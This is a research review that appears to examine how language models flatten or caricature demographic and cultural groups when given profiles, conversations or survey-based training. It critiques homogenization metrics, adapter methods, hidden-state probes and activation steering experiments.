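Giving a model a person's demographic profile can make its answers more accurate on average but still make each person look like a typical member of their group. This within-group homogenization often occurs with caricature. For example, a model can give nearly the same answers for all older people and also exaggerate how much they differ from younger people. Training a model on survey data can instead make its answers for people from different countries nearly the same.

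### People and the centre of their group

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested whether profiles help models predict individuals' answers. They took 1,000 respondents from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and asked seven models, including GPT-5.1, 55 value questions. The models answered both with no information about the respondent and with a profile containing details such as age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

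For each respondent, the researchers correlated a model's 55 answers with the respondent's own, then averaged these correlations over all respondents. The profile raised this average for five of the seven models, by between 0.03 and 0.27.

A model can achieve such a gain without predicting anything specific to the individual, just by giving every 57-year-old clerk the usual answers of 57-year-old clerks. Zhong and colleagues therefore calculated a homogenization rate. For each group, such as people with a university degree, they took the median human answer to every question, and these medians form the group's centre. They then counted how often the model's answers for a person were closer to the centre than the person's own answers:

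$$\text{homogenization rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\|m_u-c_g\|<\|h_u-c_g\|\,\big]$$

Here m is the list of answers the model gives for person u, h is the person's own list, c is the centre of the group and N is the number of people. The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences.

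Suppose there are only two questions and the group's median answer to both is 5. A woman in the group answers 2 and 9, so her answers are a distance of 5 from the centre (the square root of 9 + 16). If the model answers 5 and 6 for her, its answers are a distance of 1 from the centre, so she counts as homogenized.

For comparison, the researchers used the answers of another randomly chosen member of the group in place of the model's, which gave a rate of about 50 percent. This is almost inevitable, because either of two randomly chosen people is equally likely to be the one nearer the centre. The table shows the models' results, including those from a further experiment in which a conversation replaced the profile:

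| Model | Correlation, no profile | Correlation, profile | Homogenization rate, profile | Homogenization rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
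| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

When given a profile, Qwen2.5-72B had both the highest correlation and the highest homogenization rate. Zhong and colleagues also ran permutation tests, in which five models had significantly higher homogenization rates with the real group labels than with shuffled ones on all six attributes. These models' answers were therefore clustering around the centre of each person's own group, not just around one set of answers for everybody.

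A rate above 50 percent isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Six attributes contain almost no information about how one clerk differs from another. A statistician who had only the profile and wanted to predict each person as accurately as possible would always guess the group's usual answers, and her homogenization rate would be close to 100 percent. A model could reach 50 percent by copying a random member of the group, but its predictions about individuals would be less accurate. The human baseline is therefore the right target for simulating a population but a poor one for guessing a single user's views.

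Two other results are harder to excuse. Qwen2.5-7B homogenized 69.4 percent of respondents even though the profile made its answers less accurate. Five of the models also placed the centres of different groups farther apart than they are in the human data. For Qwen2.5-72B, the distance between groups was 1.46 times that in the human data, but the standard deviation within groups was only 0.57 times as large. This exaggeration is an error, because the statistician's guesses would reproduce the distance between groups correctly.

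In *CoMPosT* (2023), Cheng, Piccardi and Yang proposed detecting caricature by checking whether a simulated person's text differs recognizably from the model's default text and exaggerates features associated with the person's group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that models used in place of human participants can misportray identity groups and flatten the differences within them.

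A low homogenization rate doesn't prove that a model treats people as individuals, because answers with random errors also lie far from a group's centre. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 28 percent, but the profile made its answers slightly less accurate, and on five of the six attributes the rate was no higher than chance would produce.

### Conversations in place of profiles

A chatbot usually learns about a user from conversation, not from a list of attributes. Zhong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 play each respondent in conversations of up to five turns, asking another model for advice on careers or investments. In one, the user mentions that he is 57 and does clerical work in Serbia, then asks which short course would raise his pay fastest. The seven models read these conversations and answered the WVS questions as the user.

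Homogenization fell for all seven models, to below 50 percent in five of them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short label triggers a group stereotype, whereas a conversation presents the same facts alongside details about one person.

Their other measurements give little support to the idea that the models captured individual respondents. Four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, predicted respondents less accurately after a conversation than with no information. Variation within groups shrank further in six models and increased only in GPT-5.1, from 0.55 to 0.69 of the human standard deviation. The distance between groups was below the human level in five models. In Llama-3.1-70B, it fell from 1.03 to 0.60 times the human distance. The average distance between a model's answers and the group's centre also shrank for five models, which is hard to reconcile with their lower homogenization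 rates.

One likely reason is that a conversation about spreadsheet courses contains little information about God or the family. The instructions also differed, since the profile prompt called for a response personalized to the user, while the conversation prompt told the model to answer as the user. Wedgwood and colleagues found that this kind of change alone can shift a model's answers.

The effect also depends on the model and the length of the conversation. In the career conversations, GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was still 80.5 percent after three turns but fell to 23.6 percent after five, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed above 70 percent throughout. Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats between people and language models. For three of the four models, answers based on these conversations were significantly farther from the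 group's centre than answers based on a profile. But an answer can be farther from the centre without being closer to the person's own views.

In a small additional experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the profile along with true statements about the respondent's values, such as being sceptical of government. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 percent. They suspect that the model used the statements as further clues to the person's group. If so, a chatbot that stores short summaries of its users' values could stereotype them more.

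### Variety across answers and within one answer

Profiles affect a model's answers only while they are in the prompt, but training can change its answers to everyone. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, cite several studies since 2020 that found models' responses were less varied after post-training. They agree but argue that much of the useful variety reappears inside longer responses.

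Lake and colleagues compared the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 Chat, its post-trained counterpart. The models answered 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history was. The researchers sampled five responses to each question and measured the word overlap between each pair, dividing the number of word stems they shared by the total number of distinct stems in the two responses. On the controversial topics, the average overlap rose from 0.17 in the pretrained model to 0.36 in the chat model, which confirms the earlier findings.

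The responses grew from an average of 37 words to 412. GPT-4 then classified each response on the controversial topics as yes, no, both or other. The pretrained model usually took one side, though not always the same one. The chat model gave both sides much more often and was more consistent across responses. On the open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues looked for material in the pretrained model's responses that was missing from the chat model's. GPT-4 rated most of the responses containing such material as unhelpful.

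In terms of Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap, the model had lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism. This is a good defence of post-training for advice and essays, with two reservations. Two long responses on one subject may share more words than two short ones simply because they are longer, and GPT-4, itself post-trained, may underrate material in an unfamiliar style. The defence is much weaker for survey questions, where the model can choose only one option. It doesn't help with personas either, because a user who asks for the view of one devout Egyptian woman doesn't want a summary of everybody's opinions. Lake and colleagues did not test whether the chat model distinguished between cultural groups.

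Placing three example questions with good responses before each new question made a pretrained model more helpful with a smaller loss of variety, without changing the model's weights. On the controversial topics, GPT-4's average rating of the model's helpfulness rose from 2.21 to 4.00 out of 5, compared with 4.78 for the chat model. Word overlap rose only from 0.17 to 0.23. These tests contained no human answer distributions, so they don't show whether such a model would also give more faithful answers for different groups.

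### Six models trained on survey answers

One remedy for models that misrepresent countries is to train them on real answers from those countries. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters this way, using 31 WVS questions and 14 countries, among them Nigeria, Jordan, China, Bolivia and the United States. They trained on 20 respondents per country and tested on 80 others. Each prompt described a respondent by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and the model learned to give that person's real answer. Zhang and colleagues also trained a second version of each model without the American and Australian data.

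They calculated both alignment and diversity from one similarity score. For ordered options, the score resembles the one Wightman and colleagues used, and runs from 0 for answers at opposite ends of the scale to 1 for identical answers. For unordered options, it is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer for a persona and the real respondent's answer. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers for two personas from different countries. Both alignment and diversity are multiplied by 100.

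Training improved alignment in every model, by between 1.7 points (Gemma-2) and 11.9 points (Mistral). Diversity fell sharply. The last two columns show how many different options a model used per question, on average:

| Model | Diversity before training | Diversity after training | Diversity after training without US and Australia | Options used before | Options used after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
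| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| People | 37.9 | | | 3.61 | |

After training, Qwen2.5 gave nearly every persona the same answer to a given question, regardless of the persona's country. Zhang and colleagues call this anchoring to the majority: the models learned the most common answer and gave it to everyone.

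The second half of this explanation fits the data better than the first. The models converged on one answer, but it was often not the most common one. If Qwen2.5 had learned the most common answer to each question, nearly all its responses would have matched it, but only 56 percent did. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of people chose "trust somewhat", yet nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues call this a cautious choice that stays close to most of the human answers. But an answer that more than half of people give always has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers, so "trust somewhat" would have been closer.

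The comparison with people also overstates how much the models flatten differences between countries. The human score of 37.9 compares individuals from different countries, so it includes disagreement within each country. If people in each of two countries split evenly on a yes-or-no question, two people from different countries will disagree half the time. This gives a diversity of 50 even though the countries don't differ.

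Zhang and colleagues also ran the models at temperature 0, so each persona got only the model's most likely answer. A model could correctly estimate that 54 percent of a group would choose one option and 27 percent another, yet still give the first option for every member, making its answers far less diverse than people's. The temperature setting can't explain why diversity fell during training, from 31.2 to 5.1 for Qwen2.5, because that fall was in how often the most likely answer changed from persona to persona. However, some of the variety before training may have been noise, since a model that reacts to irrelevant details in a prompt also scores well on diversity.

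The effects on individual groups were mixed. For the group of Nigerians whose answers the models had matched worst, Qwen2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6. Gemma-2, Qwen3 and Mistral improved for this group when they were trained on all 14 countries, although Zhang and colleagues write that all the model families got worse. All six models did get worse for the group when the Western data, from the United States and Australia, were left out.

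### Neurons before and after training

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which turns the hidden state into a longer list of numbers before passing on a result. Each number is the activation of one "neuron". For every question, the researchers recorded the 100 neurons with the highest activation in each layer, then pooled each layer's neurons over all 31 questions. A layer's pool could contain anywhere from 100 neurons, if the same ones were recorded for every question, to 3,100, if none were recorded twice.

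In most cases, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons in a model's original pool remained in it after training. The new neurons amounted to less than half of the original pool for most models and about a quarter for Qwen2.5. Zhang and colleagues connect this with a known tendency of neural networks to find solutions that use few independent patterns. In their account, training compresses what the model represents about culture into a small space and loses the finer distinctions.

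They rightly present this as an interpretation rather than proof of a cause. They did not train a comparison model on unrelated material, such as medical multiple-choice questions, which might have changed the neurons just as much. They also did not alter the neurons to see whether diversity returned. The smaller pool could be a result of the uniform answers rather than their cause. Because the pool combines neurons across questions, its size doesn't show whether the hidden states for a Nigerian persona and an American one became more alike.

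### Five countries with separate training

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tests whether giving each country its own version of the model reduces flattening. It takes survey responses from 20 countries and uses language models to turn each person's answers into requests for advice, each with a response the person would prefer and one they would not. In one example, an Indian rice farmer asks whether to switch to a crop that needs less water. The preferred response tells him to adapt for the good of his village, and the other tells him to keep to his family's tradition.

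The researchers then trained separate adapters on Llama-3.1-8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They trained the adapters with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of post-training that makes preferred responses more likely relative to the others without a separate reward model.

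Agarwal and colleagues tested the results with a different survey, GLOBE, which places countries on nine cultural dimensions such as assertiveness and acceptance of unequal power. The adapted models answered 900 dilemmas, and another model scored their responses from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. The average error against the target country's scores fell by between 15.7 percent (Japan) and 27.7 percent (India). In blind comparisons, evaluators from India, Brazil and Japan chose the adapted model's response as more typical of their country about 66 percent of the time, although the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant.

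The differences between countries survived much less well. On average, the real profiles of two countries were 0.494 points apart on each dimension, while two adapted models were only 0.089 apart. The models therefore kept about 18 percent of the variation between countries. (This is a ratio of distances, so it isn't comparable with Cultural Divergence Preservation, which falls roughly with the square of the differences.)

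India's average error fell by 0.361, from 1.304 to 0.943. If the Indian adapter is about as far from the others as the average pair of adapters, another country's adapter would have an error of at most about 1.03 for India, still far below the original model's. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a shift that all five adapters share, and only a smaller part can be specific to India. Even after training, the model's error for India was almost twice the average distance between two countries.

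Agarwal and colleagues attribute the compression to the training method. When they replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, the models kept 23 percent of the variation after one pass through the data and 30 percent after two. They also found that a simple classifier could identify a respondent's country from the training data 78 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent from the original survey answers and 20 percent by chance. The training data clearly contain differences between countries, but a classifier can detect even small differences if they are consistent, so some of the compression may have occurred when the models wrote the training examples.

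The 18 percent figure also depends on the scoring. The country profiles come from questionnaires that middle managers filled in, while a language model scored the adapters' responses. A point on one scale may not equal a point on the other. If the scoring model rarely gives extreme scores, the adapters will look more alike than they are. The comparison between DPO and supervised fine-tuning is more reliable because both were scored the same way.

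### Choosing adapters by question and profile

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, blame flattening on conflicts during training. If one group's answers push a weight up and another group's push it down, a model with a single set of weights may settle on a compromise that suits neither. Their system, also called CUMA, tries to keep such conflicts apart. It doesn't have an adapter for each culture. Instead, it has eight shared adapters and chooses among them as follows:

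1. It turns the user's profile into a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", and a separate model converts the sentence into a list of numbers.
2. At a given layer, a small component called a router combines this list with the hidden state, which represents the text of the question. It then gives each of the eight adapters a score.
3. The two adapters with the highest scores become active, and the router weights them according to their scores. The other six have no effect.
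4. Training changes the active adapters and the router. An additional term in the training objective encourages the router to use all eight adapters.

For a hidden state h, the layer's output is

$$h' = W_0h+\sum_{i=1}^{8}g_i\,B_iA_i\,h$$

where W₀ holds the original weights, which never change, and A and B are the two small matrices that make up adapter i. The weight g is zero for the six inactive adapters. Two people with different profiles can thus ask the same question and activate different adapters, while people with similar profiles can share them.

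On a benchmark built from WVS data, CUMA with Llama-3.1-8B chose the respondent's answer 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 45.3 percent for retraining all of the model's weights and 46.5 percent for the best system that chose adapters from the text alone. CUMA's predicted answer distributions were also closer to the human ones, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.187 versus 0.221 for full retraining. With a second model, Qwen3-8B, removing the profile from the router lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. For groups missing from the training data, accuracy was only about 2.5 points lower than with training on the full data.

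These tests all measure fidelity. Sun and colleagues also claim that CUMA preserves cultural diversity, but their evidence is indirect. One measure is the entropy of the model's predictions, which was about 1.38 with ordinary adapters and 1.17 with CUMA. They interpret the drop as a move from vague compromises towards clear cultural positions. But members of a real group disagree with each other, so more confident predictions could equally mean that the model is homogenizing each group. The improved Wasserstein distance is evidence against an extreme version of this problem, but doesn't rule the problem out.

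The other measure is the share of distinct word pairs in generated text, which rose from about 0.45 to 0.52. The wording became more varied, but not necessarily in ways that reflect differences between cultures. Sun and colleagues also found that the router used similar combinations of adapters for culturally similar countries, such as those in the Confucian group. The router therefore distinguishes between countries, but this does not show how much the final answers differ or whether they differ as much as people's answers do.

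The theory behind CUMA also has a gap. Sun and colleagues prove that a model limited to one central value will settle on the average of conflicting groups. If half the training data answers 1 and the other half 10, for example, the model will settle on 5.5. A language model has no such limit, since it can give 1 and 10 a probability of one half each and use the profile in the prompt to choose between them. The proof also assumes that differences between groups are much larger than differences within them. WVS answers often don't fit this assumption. In Chae and colleagues' data, for example, the six countries all lay close to their common average.

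Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each country, so Indian and Japanese answers never updated the same weights. Most of the variation between countries still disappeared. Conflicts during training may contribute to this flattening in a shared model, but they can't be the only cause.

Sun and colleagues could test their claim with material they already have, because CUMA predicts a full answer distribution for each profile and their data cover 65 countries. They would need to compare the predicted and human distributions on two measures: the distances between countries and the variation within each country.

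## Cultural divisions in a model's internal states

A model that gives the same answer for two groups may still represent the groups differently before it answers. A latent division is a difference between groups in a model's hidden states, whether or not it appears in the text. Zhang and colleagues found that trained models gave personas from different countries nearly identical responses, but they compared only the options the models chose. If latent divisions match the differences between real groups, a model with uniform answers already contains distinctions that a pluralistic model needs. If they come from stereotypes or the wording of the prompt, expressing them in the answers could make the answers worse.

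### How a difference can stay out of the text

A language model passes text through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token given the text before it. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, uses 2,560 numbers for each token. The hidden state after the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a hidden state has only two numbers. The question about God produces the state (2, 1) when the model plays an Egyptian and (−1, 1) when it plays an American. A projection measures how far a state lies along a chosen axis. If the vector u has length 1 and points along the axis, the projection of the state h is

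$$h\cdot u = h_1u_1+h_2u_2$$

The size of a latent division depends on the axis a researcher chooses. On the first axis, where u is (1, 0), the projections are 2 and −1, so the personas lie 3 apart. On the second, where u is (0, 1), both projections are 1, so the personas coincide. On the diagonal halfway between them, the personas lie about 2.1 apart.

The model computes its answer in much the same way. Each possible token has a list of numbers, and the model scores the token by combining that list with the final hidden state. If the list for the answer "5" is (0, 1), the token scores 1 for both personas, however much their first numbers differ. If the lists for all ten answers start with 0, the Egyptian and American personas have identical answer distributions.

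Later layers can cancel a difference between two personas that appears in a middle layer. The difference can also survive into the output probabilities without changing the most likely answer. If a neutral answer has a probability of 95 percent for one persona and 88 percent for the other, a model at temperature 0 gives that answer to both every time. Repeated sampling at a higher temperature would reveal this division, so a researcher should try that before looking for it in the hidden states.

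### Persona Projection Divergence

*The Wedge Questions*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, builds on earlier findings that post-training makes a model's text more uniform across cultures. Its main claim is that the same training appears to sharpen the distinctions between cultures in the model's hidden states, which it calls the "Alignment Paradox". It proposes a measure of these latent divisions called Persona Projection Divergence (PPD). PPD is meant to pick out, from a large set, "wedge questions" on which the hidden states for different cultural personas separate strongly, including those on which the written answers look the same.

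The abstract describes PPD only as a geometric measure. It includes no formula, model names or numbers, and doesn't specify which axis the researchers use, which layer the states come from or whether the measure adjusts for the size of the vectors. In the two-number illustration, the distance can be anywhere from 0 to 3, depending only on the choice of axis.

The abstract also suggests that sharpening might happen because, to produce neutral text consistently, a model has to encode where cultural distinctions lie. This is plausible for a model that writes a balanced passage, because it has to represent the positions it is balancing. But a model can answer 5 to every question without encoding these distinctions.

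Sharpening could also have a simpler cause. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, and a persona prompt is an instruction, so the hidden states may track the persona more closely on every subject after post-training. In that case, the hidden states for different personas should also move apart on questions where culture hardly matters, such as arithmetic. If neutrality causes the sharpening instead, it should be greatest on the questions where post-training made the answers most neutral.

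### British and Chinese academics

In one experiment, personas were easy to tell apart in the model's hidden states but hard to distinguish in its text. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles by combining each of 45 prompts with six academic personas, three British and three Chinese. For each text, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens at each layer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict nationality from the hidden states.

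The best layer was the 18th of 35, where a probe trained on 216 of the texts correctly identified the persona's nationality in all 54 others. In cross-validation, which repeats such a test on different parts of the training data, its accuracy was 96.8 percent.

The British and Chinese texts looked much the same. Jackson and colleagues compared the grammar of 1,734 sentences and counted features such as hedges (words like "perhaps" that soften a claim). Hedges appeared in 6.6 percent of the British sentences and 8.3 percent of the Chinese ones, and neither this nor any other difference was statistically significant. A second classifier, which used only words and pairs of words, identified 46 percent of the 54 test texts correctly. In cross-validation it got 37 percent right, which is worse than guessing, probably because all six versions of a prompt read alike. When one British version is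 held out for testing, the training data contain up to three Chinese versions of the same text and only two British ones, so a classifier that relies on topic tends to give the wrong answer.

A probe's accuracy is meaningful only on new texts. With 2,560 numbers per text and only 216 texts, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training texts perfectly, even with random labels. Jackson and colleagues also shuffled the nationality labels 100 times, retraining the probe each time, and its average accuracy fell to 49.9 percent. When they trained the probe on one family of prompts and tested it on another, accuracy was above 84 percent in five of six combinations and 59 percent in the sixth.

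Even with these controls, the probe may be detecting the word "Chinese" a few lines earlier rather than a culturally specific way of writing. Every prompt names the persona's nationality, and the hidden states of all later tokens can carry that information. A researcher could test this by describing the same personas through their home towns and universities, without naming a nationality, and checking whether the original probe still works. The comparison of texts also covered only vocabulary, grammar and tone, so the introductions could still have differed in what they argued.

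### Where personas separate

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where personas differ most. They used post-trained versions of Llama 3, Granite and Mistral, each with 32 layers and 7 or 8 billion parameters. The 14 personas covered political views, ethical theories and personality traits, such as conservatism, utilitarianism and extraversion. For each persona, the researchers gave the models 300 statements that someone with that persona would make and 300 that they would not, and recorded the hidden state of each statement's last token.

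The two kinds of statement overlapped in the early layers and separated most in the final third. For agreeableness in Llama 3, the distance between the centres of the two groups grew from 0.40 in layer 1 to 27.57 in layer 31.

Much of that increase may only mean that the numbers in later layers are larger. The silhouette score avoids this problem. For each statement, a is its average distance from the other statements in its own group and b is its average distance from those in the other group:

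$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Multiplying every hidden state by ten multiplies both a and b by ten and leaves s unchanged. A value of s near 0 means the groups overlap, and the maximum is 1. For agreeableness, s rose from 0.50 to 0.79. The later layer separates the statements better, but the improvement is much smaller than a factor of 68.

Cintas and colleagues also searched for the numbers in Llama 3's last layer that best distinguished each persona's statements. Of the layer's 4,096 numbers, the five ethical theories shared 719, and each theory had only 15 to 57 of its own. The four political personas shared 386, and each had 84 to 227 of its own. An axis built to isolate one ethical outlook would therefore also pick up much of the others, and the same could be true of neighbouring cultures.

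These results are weaker evidence about cultural role play than the word "persona" implies, because the models read statements and did not adopt a persona. A remark about enjoying risk and a remark about being quiet mean different things, so any model that represents their meanings has to separate them. None of the personas was a nationality, and a language model wrote all the statements, in English. Cintas and colleagues describe their findings as correlations.

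### Before and after post-training

The claim in *The Wedge Questions* is about a change, so testing it requires a pretrained and a post-trained version of the same model. The preprint *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* has such a comparison, although its personas differ in age and gender instead of culture. The models answered open questions as each persona, many of them about advertising and websites. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues averaged the final-layer hidden states of each persona's responses and calculated the average straight-line distance between personas. They then repeated this with more detailed personas, adding education, decision style and background:

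| Model | Age and gender, pretrained | Age and gender, post-trained | Five attributes, pretrained | Five attributes, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.10 | 7.81 | 3.17 | 3.60 |
| Qwen-72B | 9.13 | 14.38 | 5.97 | 5.90 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 8.23 | 14.19 | 5.82 | 6.43 |

In all six models, the detailed personas lay closer together than the simple ones, by 54 to 59 percent in the post-trained models and 23 to 35 percent in the pretrained ones. The difference is larger after post-training because post-training increased the distance between simple personas by more than half, as the sharpening hypothesis predicts. Detailed personas stayed about as far apart as before, or moved slightly farther apart. The table therefore supports a different reading from the preprint's, which calls the shorter distance between detailed personas a collapse and concludes that post-training makes it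 worse.

The distances are not adjusted for the size of the vectors, but a uniform increase in size can't explain this pattern. In Qwen-72B, the distance for simple personas rose from 9.13 to 14.38 after post-training. If every vector had grown by the same factor, the distance for detailed personas would have risen from 5.97 to about 9.4, but it was 5.9.

The distances partly reflect what the models wrote, because the hidden states come from the models' own responses. The post-trained Qwen-72B also handles images, but the pretrained version's name doesn't indicate that it does, so the two may differ in more than post-training. The preprint is also inconsistent in places. For example, a figure caption gives 9.79 for the detailed personas in Qwen-72B, but the table gives 5.90.

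The preprint tests whether longer prompts could explain why more detailed personas have more similar internal states. In Qwen-72B, descriptions of 15 to 2,050 tokens with the same attributes gave distances of 13.1 to 15.4, with no steady decline as length increased. But a bare 12-token table of attributes gave a distance of only 9.9, so format matters a good deal. The finding that detail makes personas more similar agrees with Chae and colleagues' result for text, in which the most detailed personas preserved the least difference between countries.

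Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Alignment Veto* that post-training mostly suppresses cultural knowledge rather than erasing it. They put survey questions to 26 models for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused, they examined the probabilities it had assigned to the answer options at that point. On 29 sensitive questions, the models' probabilities were closer to the survey data when they refused (an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.259) than when they answered (0.320).

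The comparison partly reflects which questions the models refused. They refused most often on LGBTQ+ questions, where they were reasonably accurate when they did answer, while on gender equality they answered readily but inaccurately. On a wider set of 222 questions, the advantage in average answers disappeared. OLMo-32B's training history is better evidence. Over three stages of post-training, its refusals on the sensitive questions rose from 9 to 36 percent, while the accuracy of its answers rose from 0.60 to 0.67. Accuracy would probably have fallen if the training had damaged the underlying knowledge.

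Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) argue in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that models keep local cultural knowledge, although they often default to English-centred responses in other languages. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested whether models use a person's local units of measurement and found that models could often work out the cultural context without acting on it.

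### Steering answers through hidden states

Researchers can test whether a direction in a model's hidden states affects its answers by shifting the states along that direction and seeing whether the answers change. Dang and Masud (2026) did this with small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma in *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models*. They had learned little about Qwen from direct survey questions, because it answered 40 percent of them with a 5 or 6 out of 10 regardless of the culture named in the prompt.

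They therefore had a model turn ten WVS questions into 600 dilemmas with two options each. The question about God became, for example, a choice between supporting and opposing a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. Half of the dilemmas served to build the steering vectors and half to test them:

1. The model reads a dilemma followed by the option that represents one value, and the researchers record its hidden state at a given layer.
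2. It reads the same dilemma followed by the opposite option, and they record that state too.
3. They subtract the second state from the first and average the differences over many dilemmas, which gives the steering vector v.
4. While the model answers a new dilemma, they add a multiple of v to its hidden state:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

In the two-number example, if v is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, the state (2, 1) becomes (2.5, 1). The effect on the answer is the change in one option's probability relative to the other's.

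Qwen's and Gemma's answers shifted clearly at α = 0.2, while Llama's did so only at 0.4. In Gemma, the most effective layers were 12 to 15, whereas Jackson and colleagues could best read nationality at layer 18 of the same 4-billion-parameter model. The tasks were different, but an intervention may well work better at a layer before the one where personas separate most, because more of the model can still act on it.

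The experiment shows that some directions related to cultural values can change a model's answers. It doesn't show that the difference between an Egyptian and an American persona does so, because the vectors came from contrasts between answers, not between personas. The main experiments also lack a comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the answers. The dilemmas are also imperfect substitutes for the survey questions. For example, a devout member of a religious minority could well support elective holidays.

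Steering was also imprecise. Dang and Masud used two axes that political scientists derived from WVS data. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression. Steering along one axis also moved the answers along the other, by 0.7 to 0.9 times as much. Dang and Masud interpret this as a sign that the models have learned a real pattern, since the two axes have a correlation of 0.474 in the human data. But if both axes have the same spread, that correlation means people who are one unit higher on one axis are on average only 0.47 units higher on the other. The two axes therefore seem to be more strongly linked in the models than in people.

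The results were even less consistent when broken down by area of life. Steering Qwen towards self-expression moved its answers towards self-expression in workplace dilemmas (+0.15) but away from it in legal ones (−0.22), and the overall effect was almost zero. In legal dilemmas, steering Gemma along one axis moved its answers more than twice as far along the other axis as along the steered one.

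### Testing a suspected wedge question

Suppose a researcher finds that Egyptian and American personas lie far apart in a model's hidden states on the question about God. Before calling this a hidden conflict of values, the researcher would need separate controls to show that the separation is reliable, that it comes from the cultures the personas represent, that it resembles a difference between real people, and that it influences the answer.

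Paraphrases test whether the wording of the personas caused the separation. In the preprint, three wordings of the same personas gave average distances of 16.3, 16.3 and 16.8 in Qwen-72B. The average is therefore stable, but each persona could still have moved with each wording. Comparing the distance between two wordings of the Egyptian persona with the distance between the Egyptian and American personas would be more informative. If the first is as large as the second, the division comes from the wording. Some of the wordings should imply the country without naming it. All should be in one language, because Zahraei and colleagues found internal features that responded much more strongly to the language of a prompt than to the country in it. When asked in Arabic, the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 percent of the questions, compared with 46.5 percent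 in English.

A researcher who chooses the axis that best separates the personas will find some separation even in noise, and one who screens hundreds of questions will find a few with a large gap by chance. To guard against this, researchers can choose the axis using half of the wordings, measure the gap on the other half, and run a permutation test that repeats both steps after each shuffle of the country labels.

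Normalization corrects for changes in the size of the vectors. If training doubles every number, (2, 1) and (−1, 1) become (4, 2) and (−2, 2), and the distance grows from 3 to 6 although the relation between the personas is the same. Dividing by the average length of the vectors removes this effect. Dividing by the spread across wordings also shows whether the personas have become easier to tell apart. If the distance grows from 3 to 6 while the standard deviation grows from 1 to 3, the gap shrinks from three standard deviations to two, so the personas are harder to tell apart even though the distance has doubled.

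A separation that passes these tests may still reflect a stereotype from the training text. To check, researchers need some survey questions on which Egyptians and Americans differ greatly and others on which they hardly differ. If the internal separation is about as large for both kinds of question, it probably only reflects which country the prompt named. If the model separates the personas most on questions where the real groups agree, a stereotype is the more likely explanation.

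The existing comparisons with people are discouraging. At the points in the text where Jackson and colleagues' probe gave its strongest signals, the British personas used more hedges, which fits earlier research on human academic writing. But they also used more boosters (words like "clearly" that strengthen a claim), whereas one study of human abstracts found more boosters in Chinese journals. In the preprint, the correlation between real disagreement among groups and the differences in the models' answers ranged from −0.37 to 0.30 across three tasks. The preprint included only pairs of groups that disagree strongly, which tends to weaken any correlation. Even so, its results suggest that sharper internal divisions are not necessarily more accurate. Post-trained Qwen-72B had more distance between simple personas than its pretrained version, but a worse correlation on political opinions (−0.12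 compared with 0.14).

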